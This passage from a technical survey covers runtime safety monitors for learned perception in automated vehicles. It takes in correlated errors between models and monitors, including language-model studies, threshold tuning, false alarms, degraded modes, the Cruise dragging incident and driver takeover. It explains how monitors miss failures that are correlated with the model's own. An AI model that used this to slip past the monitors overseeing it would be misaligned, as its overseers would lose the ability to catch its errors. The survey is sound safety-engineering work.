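Research on language models offers further evidence, because many models can easily be given the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *A Systematic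 Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, for code written by language models, voting achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if failures had been independent.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether reading a model's internal activity, as many monitors do, makes shared errors less common. Pairs of language models judged the same claims, and the study counted how often both accepted a false one. Using their internal activity instead of their written answers reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13% to 9%. This improvement came entirely from higher accuracy, and the errors remained just as correlated. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one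 method, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

### What a small correlation costs

A model that fails once in 1,000 cases fails 1,000 times in a million cases. A monitor that misses 10% of those failures lets 100 through, or one in 10,000 cases. One that misses 50% lets 500 through, or one in 2,000.

The same monitor could produce both figures. Engineers might measure the 10% on failures they created by darkening or blurring images, and the 50% might apply to the failures the model actually has on the road. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula that shows how little correlation this requires. Let *p*₁ be the model's error rate, *p*₂ the share of all cases in which the monitor would let an error through, and ρ the correlation between the two events. Then

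P(undetected error) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the result is:

| Correlation ρ | Share of failures missed | Undetected errors per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.042 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.095 | 100% | 1,000 |

Here, a correlation of 0.04 makes undetected errors five times as common, though it would look negligible in most studies. At 0.095, the highest value possible with these rates, the monitor misses every failure. A correlation coefficient is therefore a poor guide when failures are rare, and it is better to report the share of the model's failures that the monitor misses.

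That share changes whenever the model does. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned driving network and a lidar-based safety monitor that could trigger emergency braking. They tested the network at successive stages of training and found that improving it could make the monitor less effective, even to the point where the car as a whole crashed more often. In a hypothetical case, an early version of the network causes 100 dangerous situations and the monitor resolves 90 of them, leaving 10 crashes. A later version causes only 40, but most are of a kind the monitor handles badly, so it resolves only 25, leaving 15 crashes.

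### Setting a threshold for failures nobody has seen

Every score-based monitor needs a threshold, and engineers have to choose it using failures they already know about. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They built 24 monitors for image classifiers from four standard detectors, including box abstraction and the energy score, and exposed each one to nine threats, such as unknown classes, blur and adversarial attacks. For every combination they chose the threshold in four ways:

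- using ordinary images alone
- adding examples of the threat that the monitor would face in the test
- adding examples of the eight other threats
- adding examples of all nine.

Thresholds were best when the tuning data contained ordinary images and examples of the threat used in the test, but engineers cannot collect examples of a failure they have not foreseen. A broad set of other threats was a poor substitute because it spread the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions so widely that no threshold separated them well. When the data already included the eight other threats, adding the test threat made no significant difference because its examples were too small a share of the data. For teams that cannot predict the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images alone, which still include some that the model misclassifies.

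The quantity that engineers optimise matters too. A common choice is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of rejections that were errors) with recall (the share of errors rejected). If 80% of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an excellent F1 score of 0.89. In 116 of the 864 runs, tuning for F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image. Dang and colleagues avoided this by balancing the data or by using the g-mean:

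g-mean = √(recall × share of correct outputs accepted)

This metric is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Selecting a monitor by this metric tends to favour availability, while selecting one by F1 on balanced data catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so the choice of metric should depend on the application's hazards.

Many published results come from splitting one test set in half, tuning the monitor on the first half and testing it on the second. The monitor is therefore tuned on the same kind of failure it is tested on, and it is likely to perform worse on a new kind.

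### Rare errors and frequent frames

Test sets usually contain far more errors than a drive does. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of errors and rejects only 1% of correct outputs, which would be much better than the perception monitors described so far. Over a million frames, its alarms depend heavily on how often the model is wrong:

| Model's error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
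|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |

The monitor is the same in every row, but as the model improves, a larger share of the alarms are false, until almost all of them are. At ten frames per second, rejecting 1% of correct frames causes a false alarm about every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and a car that braked for each one could not operate.

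Requiring several alarms in a row would help. If frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would begin at one frame in a million, or about once every 28 hours. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next.

The model's own errors cluster for the same reason, and the clusters cause the harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's software keeps tracking the vehicle through a few missed detections but loses it after nine in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Nine consecutive misses would almost never happen if the detector missed one frame in ten at random, but they would happen with one vehicle in ten if it consistently missed that vehicle. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so engineers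 should measure the error rate per encounter with an object as well as per frame.

Guerin and colleagues showed how much the two counts can differ. They simulated a car encountering a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars, and repeated the scene 53 times with various image disturbances. Their monitor checked for low contrast and for detections that appeared implausibly, and the car stopped at any alarm.

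| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and rarely interfered when the results were counted frame by frame. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the trip. The simulation exaggerates this loss because the car stopped instantly and never restarted, but a real car that brakes for no reason may also be hit from behind.

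### A procedure for testing a monitor

The following procedure combines these results. It applies to one version of the model, one version of the monitor and one fallback.

1. **Define an error.** State the tolerance, such as the required overlap, and which errors are dangerous. Choose a unit that matches the harm, usually an encounter with an object.
2. **Separate the data.** Keep one set for training the monitor, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test. Split them by place or by drive, as Dario and colleagues did with runways, because neighbouring frames are almost copies of each other.
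3. **Choose the threshold, then test it on something new.** Leave one known type of failure out of the tuning data, measure the monitor on it, and repeat for each type. The worst result is a better forecast for unforeseen failures than the average.
4. **Report all three metrics at the error rate expected on the road.** Add the error rate among accepted outputs and the number of false alarms per hour. Compare the safety gain with random rejection of the same share of cases.
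5. **Measure the overlap.** Collect the model's real failures and calculate the share that the monitor misses, separately for each condition, such as night or rain. If the monitor has its own perception, compare the number of joint failures with the number expected under independence, *F*₁*F*₂/*T*, where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the failures of each component in *T* tests.
6. **Attack what the two components share.** List every sensor, computer, data source and preprocessing step that both of them use. Disturb each one with noise, blur, frozen frames and delays, and check whether the monitor still responds when the model produces no output at all.
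7. **Run the whole loop.** Connect the monitor to the fallback in simulation, and count the accidents it prevents, the accidents it causes and the trips it interrupts.
8. **State the uncertainty.** If the monitor catches all of *n* independent failures, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/*n* of such failures. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 failures without a single miss. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases needs some 300,000 labelled cases to produce them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extreme reliability life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.
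9. **Repeat the test after every retraining.** This applies even when the new model makes fewer errors.

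## Choosing a degraded mode and a safe state

Once a monitor has rejected the model's output, the vehicle must choose another operating mode and switch to it. These are the planning and execution steps of the MAPE-K loop. Many alarms are false, so stopping at every one is impractical. Engineers therefore define modes between normal driving and a standstill, and rules for switching between them.

### A ladder of modes

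Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, sorted malfunctions into five degraded states, according to an outside investigation that Cruise (2024) made public. In the first and mildest state, the car finished its shift. In the second, it completed its current trip under stricter limits and returned for repair. In the third, it pulled over at the roadside. In the fourth, the main driving system had partly failed, and a secondary system slowed the car gradually and steered it clear of places such as intersections. In the fifth, the main system had failed completely, and the car stopped quickly in its lane.

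Each of these states begins with a detected malfunction, so a perception model that misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning would not trigger any of them. A ladder for a learned model also needs triggers from the model's monitors. The table shows an invented example for a driverless taxi that drives on city streets and has a learned perception model and a simple lidar algorithm.

| Mode | Trigger | Remaining capability | Time limit |
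|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | None | Everything in the ODD, up to 50 km/h | None |
| Lower speed | Rain or dirt shortens the detection range | Normal driving at up to 35 km/h | Until the range recovers |
| Restricted manoeuvres | A rear sensor fails | Normal driving without lane changes | End of the trip |
| Simpler perception | The monitor rejects the learned model several times in a row | Following the lane at up to 20 km/h and stopping for any obstacle | 60 seconds |
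| Stop at the roadside | The 60 seconds run out, or a second fault occurs | One slow move to a kerb that the sensors can check | 20 seconds |
| Stop in lane | The car cannot check a path to the roadside | Braking along the current path | About 3 seconds, then waiting for help |

The time limits matter because the longer a car drives in a degraded mode, the more likely it is to meet a situation it can't handle. If such situations arise about once per hour in the simpler-perception mode, the car has about a 1.7% chance of meeting one within a minute and about a 15% chance within ten minutes.

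The modes lower in the table demand less of the car, but they are not always safer. Pulling over usually leaves the car in a better place than stopping in its lane, but the car must locate the kerb and detect any cyclist coming up beside it. A car with unreliable perception may have to stop in its lane instead.

### Weakening a requirement by a measured amount

Engineers fix the steps of such a ladder in advance, so a car might drop to 35 km/h when 45 would be slow enough. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) presents a method for calculating the step at runtime instead. It treats degradation as temporarily weakening a requirement, and recovery as strengthening it again. It expresses the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities may change over time.

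Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. One of its requirements is:

visibility < 20 ⇒ ◇[0,5] (distance to pipeline < 10)

The ◇ symbol means "at some point in this interval", so if visibility drops below 20 metres, the vehicle must be within 10 metres of the pipeline at some point in the next 5 seconds. In murky water the software can extend this interval to at most 15 seconds, the weakest version of the requirement that the designers accept.

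The size of a weakening depends on a quantity called robustness, written ρ, which is the margin by which the vehicle meets or misses a requirement. Suppose the requirement is that thrust stays above 100 newtons for the next second, and the software predicts 110 newtons falling to 80. The lowest value misses the requirement by 20, so ρ = −20. If the requirement were 70 newtons, ρ would be +10. The degree of weakening from requirement φ₁ to requirement φ₂ is the difference:

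Δ = ρ(φ₂) − ρ(φ₁) = 10 − (−20) = 30

An optimiser searches for the smallest Δ for which it can find a sequence of actions that meets the new requirement. In this example, it would choose a limit just below 80 newtons, because lowering the limit to 70 would weaken the requirement more than necessary. When conditions improve, it searches for the largest strengthening that the vehicle can achieve.

Chu and Garlan tested this in simulation, with 100 random combinations of murky water, thruster failures and starting positions. The vehicle inspected an average of 86.10 metres of pipeline, compared with 49.63 metres under an existing method that uses fixed responses. The distance also varied more, with a standard deviation of 36.68 metres against 23.30. The optimiser failed to find a solution in fewer than 2% of adaptation cycles.

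The calculation added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle. This was acceptable for the underwater vehicle because its controller ran only twice a second, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres during that delay. Chu and Garlan also state that the method does not suit hard safety requirements such as collision avoidance. A car could use it to decide how much speed or punctuality to give up, while the requirement to stop before hitting anyone stays fixed.

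In theory, degradation begins when the surroundings could prevent the vehicle from meeting its current requirement, whatever it does. Checking this continuously would take too much computation, so the software waits for designated events, such as a thruster failure or a drop in visibility. A silent failure produces no such event, so the vehicle would keep trying to meet the original requirement.

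### Recovering a lost guide line

In *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry*, Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen (2026) built a complete MAPE-K loop for a small wheeled robot that follows a painted line. The robot's only camera records colour and depth, and the loop runs 20 times a second on an ordinary processor.

If the robot loses sight of the nearby line but can still detect it farther ahead, it continues at 65% of its normal speed. If both views are missing for 0.6 seconds, recovery begins in two stages:

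1. The robot turns on the spot for up to 2 seconds and applies looser colour and floor checks. It accepts a line only after detecting it in five consecutive frames.
2. If the search fails, the robot drives to the nearest position where it previously detected the line, and searches again. It estimates its own movement from the camera images.

The robot stops after three failed searches. If a search succeeds, it pauses for 0.6 seconds and then keeps the looser checks for another 0.8 seconds so that it does not immediately lose the line again.

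In simulation, the researchers made the line disappear 119 times on three courses, and the robot recovered 103 times (86.6%). The first search was enough in 34 of these recoveries, and in the other 69 the robot had to drive back to a stored position. The median recovery time was 3.26 seconds. A tenth of the recoveries took 0.41 seconds or less, which is shorter than the 0.6-second wait, so the reported times probably exclude it.

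The success rate ranged from 77% on a smooth oval to 92% on a course with narrow turns, where part of the line often stayed in view. The 16 failures had three causes, sometimes combined: too few stored positions nearby, an obstacle that kept blocking the line, and errors in the estimated movement that sent the robot to the wrong place. In the failures involving movement errors, the fallback depended on the same camera that had lost the line.

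The experiment measures recovery after the robot has detected that the line is missing. A missing line is easy to detect because the camera image no longer contains enough pixels of the right colour. If the robot misidentified a reflection as the line, it would follow the reflection and the recovery process would not start.

### Switching down and back up

A vehicle that uses the same threshold to leave and re-enter a mode may switch back and forth when a reading hovers near it. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for each direction. The robot built by Berntzen and colleagues slows and turns away when an obstacle is within 1.40 metres, but resumes normal driving only when the clearance exceeds 1.65 metres. A reading that fluctuates by 10 centimetres around either value therefore does not make the robot switch modes repeatedly.

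Timers serve the same purpose for signals that are either present or absent, such as line detection. The pauses after recovery prevented repeated switching in almost all of the robot's runs. The exceptions were on a triangular course, where recovery often ended near a sharp corner. The researchers tuned the timers by trial and error in simulation and did not test how much each one contributed.

A car needs different settings for entering a degraded mode and for leaving it. If its monitor checks ten frames a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during each extra frame it waits to confirm an alarm, so it must enter the degraded mode quickly. It can take much longer to return to normal driving, since a few more seconds at low speed do little harm. The car could also begin to slow gently at the first alarm, which is easy to reverse, and wait for confirmation before stopping.

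The absence of alarms in the lower mode is weak evidence that the car can safely return to full service. A learned model that failed at 50 km/h may work well at 20 km/h because objects stay in view longer, then fail again when the car speeds up. The car should check whether the original cause of the failure is gone. It can also run the learned model in the background and compare its output with that of the simpler perception system over several encounters with obstacles. If the car steps down repeatedly on one trip, it should stay in the lower mode until someone has inspected it. Cruise based its degraded states on "latched" failures, a term that usually means the failure stays on record after the symptom disappears.

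### From the first wrong output to a standstill

The delays before braking add to the stopping distance. If *v* is the car's speed, *t* the total delay and *a* the deceleration, the car needs

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The following budget uses illustrative delays for a monitor that notices the very first wrong frame:

| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 35 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and reject the first frame | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 1.0 m |
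| Confirm with two more frames | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 1.9 m |
| Choose a mode and check the path | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 1.0 m |
| Build up brake pressure | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 1.9 m |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 1.7 s or 1.2 s | 12.1 m | 5.9 m |
| **Total** | **2.3 s or 1.8 s** | **20.4 m** | **11.7 m** |

If the monitor takes one second to detect the error, the car travels another 13.9 metres at 50 km/h, which is more than the braking distance. If it never detects the error, the budget has no upper limit. Slowing down in advance helps even when the monitor is poor, because it shortens every distance in the table.

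A gentler stop takes longer, and the car needs working perception throughout. At 2 m/s², braking from 50 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres. If the fallback is a driver, the car must also allow time for that person to take over.

### Stopping depends on perception too

Stopping without perceiving the surroundings can be dangerous, though engineers sometimes treat it as the one action that needs no knowledge of them. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) examines a mode called Safe Halt for a slow vehicle that follows road works along a motorway's hard shoulder. The mode shares its name with the later UNICAR*agil* system but had no active perception of the surroundings. The analysis found that if the vehicle failed to stop, it could drift into a lane of moving trucks or hit a broken-down car on the shoulder with people inside. If the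 mode started at the wrong moment, the vehicle could stop on an acceleration or deceleration lane.

Brettin and colleagues conclude that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the environment should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre". It may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre. The timing of a manoeuvre also depends on perception. In the example given by *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018), a car approaching a pedestrian crossing needs both self-perception and a model of which areas are free and which are hidden from view to determine when it must begin to stop.

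If perception has failed, the car must choose its safe state using information that may be wrong. A collision in San Francisco showed how this can injure someone.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan were crossing an intersection side by side. The Nissan hit a woman in the crosswalk and threw her into the taxi's lane. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, used the taxi's data to reconstruct what happened next.

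The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. That was the last moment at which a braking command would have avoided contact. The taxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before contact, when it detected something unidentified ahead, and hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either.

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, with the woman underneath. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later to pull over, reached 12 km/h and dragged her about 6 metres. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after contact.

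Cruise had designed the taxi to choose its response according to where and how severely it had been hit. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop, after which the taxi would stay where it was. A side collision called for a stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The software made several wrong estimates in succession:

| What the software had to determine | Its estimate | The actual situation |
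|---|---|---|
| Where the impact occurred | At the side | At the front |
| Whether the taxi was in a suitable lane to stop | No, because the map mislabelled the lane's edge | Yes, it was already in the outermost lane |
| Whether a person was under the taxi | It was tracking nobody there | The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout |
| Why one wheel turned differently from the others | A degraded vehicle | The woman's body was obstructing the taxi |

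The first error arose because the software used the object's track just before contact to locate the impact. The woman was so low and so close that the lidars could detect only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.

The pull-over manoeuvre worked as designed. The taxi could steer, accelerate and brake, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The main failure was in the self-perception that led the taxi to choose the manoeuvre. Correctly classifying the woman as a pedestrian would not have prevented the pull-over, because after a collision the software already treated any unidentified object as a possible person.

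The ladder of degraded states did eventually help, although by accident. A check designed to find vehicle faults detected a mismatch in wheel rotation, caused by the woman under the taxi, and triggered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after contact. The taxi then began its final stop. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

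The planning step also had a weakness, because a single uncertain estimate was enough to set the taxi moving. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that an update to the collision detection system would have kept the taxi stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation after the recall, by which time Cruise had ceased operations.

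Koopman recommends a stricter rule, under which an automated vehicle should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath. He considers a brief wait for remote help justified. The recall corrected the faulty estimate, but Koopman's rule would protect people even when such an estimate is wrong. Following it here would have required only a short wait, since the taxi was already stationary and a remote team connected within 5 seconds of the impact.

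### Stopping too often and continuing too long

Cruise had a reason to move its cars out of the way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses municipal and public records to show that automated vehicles' fallback stops can block traffic, obstruct emergency services and make access harder for passengers and pedestrians. These problems are worse when many vehicles stop at once.

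NHTSA also investigated Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised, both of which can increase the risk of a crash. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency found 10 collisions among 7,632 incidents. None of the immobilisations it reviewed led to a crash or injury, according to GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024). In a later recall, Cruise listed reduced sensor precision at close range and wrong predictions about the road user behind as possible causes of unnecessary braking.

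Unnecessary stops are common and usually minor. Cars rarely continue driving when they should stay still, but the consequences can be severe when they do. Cruise estimated that the post-collision defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven just over five million. A company that tunes its cars mainly on everyday experience will therefore receive many complaints about unnecessary stops but almost no warning that its cars may keep driving when they shouldn't.

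A simple calculation can balance the two. Let *p* be the probability that the model is wrong after an alarm, *L*_c the harm expected if it is wrong and the car continues, and *L*_s the harm expected from stopping at this spot. If continuing with a correct model costs nothing, the car should stop when

*p* > *L*_s / *L*_c

Suppose that continuing with a wrong model on a city street is 100 times as harmful as stopping there. The car should then stop at an alarm if more than 1% of its monitor's alarms are real. In the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping is far more dangerous, the ratio might be only 5 to 1, which raises the threshold to 20%. If 8% of the monitor's alarms are real, an alarm justifies a stop in the city but not on the motorway. There, the car should first switch to a lower speed or simpler perception, which reduces *L*_c while doing little harm.

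The harm from stopping also depends on whether another vehicle is close behind, which the car has to perceive.

### When no safe state exists

Sometimes every available action carries an unacceptable risk. No action is then in both *A*_env and *A*_int, so *A*_adm is empty. A car in a motorway lane with failing perception may have no safe way to change lanes, continue or stop. If it has already stopped in the lane, *Automated vehicles* (2026) favours trying to move it to the shoulder or back into traffic. But the fault might make the car swerve into a riskier lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary vehicle to start moving.

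The car then has to take the least dangerous action, which engineers cannot call safe. They can make such situations rarer by letting the car continue only if it can reach a place to stop. Before entering a tunnel, a level crossing or a stretch of motorway without a shoulder, the car would check that it could get through in its simpler-perception mode. If it could not, it would stop or take another route before entering. This rule protects the car against a loss of perception that it detects partway through, but not against a silent failure that has already corrupted the check.

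## Handing control to a driver in the vehicle

Unlike a driverless taxi, a Level 3 car can hand control to a driver at the wheel. That driver may have been watching a film for the past half hour, so the handover takes several steps. The car detects that it will soon be unable to drive, sends a takeover request and keeps driving while the driver responds. It then transfers control, or stops if nobody takes over.

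### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval conditions for automated lane keeping. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version capped speed at 60 km/h. The current series of amendments allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the four supplements adopted between 2023 and 2025 deal with other matters, such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference.

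When the car must send the request depends on the reason for it:

- Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver did nothing.
- For an unplanned event, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, it must ask upon detection.
- After a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, it must ask immediately upon detection.

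At 130 km/h the car covers 36 metres every second. If it holds that speed and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit for a minimal risk manoeuvre, an unanswered request unfolds like this:

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other distractions on its own screens | 0 m |
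| 4 s at the latest | The warning escalates and includes a vibration or similar physical cue | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimal risk manoeuvre begins | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The car may slow down during the first ten seconds, which would shorten these distances. It may also begin the manoeuvre without waiting after a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit.

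The car therefore still needs an automated fallback when a driver is present. It has to perceive the road and steer for up to 19 seconds after it asks the driver to take over. If its monitor has just rejected the perception model, something else must drive for that half kilometre, such as the simpler lidar path on the ladder of modes. The regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a sudden hazard appears and only braking at 5 m/s² or more would prevent a collision. Giving the driver ten seconds' notice would require the car to detect the hazard 361 metres in advance.

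The car must also check that there is a driver to hand over to. It sends a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, have confirmed availability within the past 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, followed by a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the check, 55 seconds can go by before the car begins to stop (30 before the warning, 15 during it and 10 after the takeover request). At 130 km/h, the car must drive itself competently for almost 2 kilometres in that time.

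### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time had a mean of 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

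Much of this range reflects how much time the experimenters offered. The longest average came from a study in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
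| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests rest on five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

The average time drivers take to resume control can obscure the slowest drivers, who matter most. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that takeover times are usually skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. In one study it cites, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79), and older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84). If the young drivers' times follow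 a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed response times, one young driver in 20 needs more than 7 seconds and about one in 125 needs more than 10.

Drivers in these experiments commonly have a time budget of seven seconds between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. In many of them, a driver who responds too slowly hits an obstacle. Under Regulation No. 157 the car should stop instead, so a slow response is inconvenient but not necessarily dangerous.

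Real drivers may be slower than the averages suggest. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested in several conditions, and practice makes drivers faster. An owner might receive a first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the averages leave out participants who never responded. On the other hand, only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may react less urgently because they are in no danger. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported in real cars.

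### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Some researchers measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure it until the first deliberate input, typically a steering angle of more than 2° or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition. They cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between scenarios, which suggests that the movement is largely a reflex.

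Even a deliberate input does not show that the driver has understood the traffic. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a fast takeover can be a sign of an unsafe one. The experiment that first tested the seven-second budget found that drivers still had poor awareness of the situation.

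Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer for this:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Across ten studies, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and researchers recommended time budgets that averaged 6.00 seconds longer, or 8.65 seconds in total. That is a little less than the ten seconds in Regulation No. 157, but it does not establish that ten seconds is enough, because the recommendations were made for different scenarios and by different standards.

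According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve as the time budget grows but then get worse, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They would like the car to predict each driver's takeover time from gaze, hand position and traffic, and to adjust the budget to match. However, they class gaze and measures of mental state as emerging predictors, and eye-tracking cameras can fail in poor light or when something blocks their view.

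Regulation No. 157 requires only an indirect check that the driver understands the situation. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car may switch off the automation only if it confirms that the driver is attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. This check would stop a driver from taking over while still looking at a phone, but a camera cannot detect whether the driver has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

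### When no request comes

Suppose a crate has fallen from a truck and lies in the car's lane, but the perception model classifies it as part of the road surface. Under the regulation, the car must request a takeover when it detects a fallen load, but it has not detected this one. It does not start the emergency manoeuvre because it has calculated no collision risk. The minimal risk manoeuvre, which follows an unanswered request or a severe failure, does not start either. This is a common-cause failure, because one missed object has prevented all three safeguards from starting.

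The driver is the only remaining protection, but a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away. The availability check uses blinking and head movements to confirm only that the driver is awake, so a person watching a film passes easily.

Even a driver who happens to look up may do so too late to stop. If the driver looks up when the crate is 150 metres away and takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond, the car travels 98 metres before it begins to brake. Stopping from 130 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 81 metres, but only 52 remain, so the car hits the crate at about 78 km/h unless the driver swerves.

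Several experiments have tested silent failures, in which the automation fails without warning the driver. The driving-simulator study *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence* compared silent and alerted failures in two scenarios, each at two levels of criticality. Silent failures lengthened takeover times, led to harsher accelerations afterwards and brought the cars closer to a collision. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made the automated steering fail and found that the speed and consistency of drivers' responses depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy the drivers were. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, found that a visual side task also changed how drivers reacted to a silent failure and where they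 looked.

In the most direct test, held on a track, TU Dresden (2022) and the German inspection company DEKRA asked one group of drivers to monitor the automation and another to do a visually demanding task on a tablet. A takeover counted as successful if the driver took the correct action before the potential collision point. Both groups coped well with a false alarm. When the car failed to warn them of a critical situation, the tablet group took over successfully only about half as often as the monitoring group.

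This result is more worrying than the 0.58 seconds that Zhang and colleagues attribute to a missing request. Their figure is a difference in average response times among people who responded, so it leaves out anyone who never noticed the problem, and those people count as failures in the track test. There is much less evidence on silent failures than on requested takeovers, though, and the size of the effect will depend on how absorbing the task is and how visible the hazard is.

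The same study found that drivers watched more closely after the system made an error. According to DEKRA, they spent 35% of a flawless ten-minute drive looking at the traffic and the parts of the car that matter for driving. This rose to about 44% after a false alarm and to 54% after a silent error. The pattern fits what human-factors researchers call complacency, where people check an automated system less as they come to trust it. It also implies that drivers of a very reliable car will be the least prepared for its rare mistakes.

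A few false alarms may therefore be harmless and may even keep drivers alert. But the learned monitors described earlier could raise one every few seconds, and the driver would soon ignore the requests or switch the system off.

### Giving control to whichever is fitter

The designs so far treat the driver as a backup. The European research project Mediator instead proposed a central system that continuously monitors both the driver and the automation and recommends which should drive. To compare them, it estimates how long each will remain fit to drive. If a tired driver is likely to become unfit in 5 minutes and the automation can continue for 20, the system would recommend the automation.

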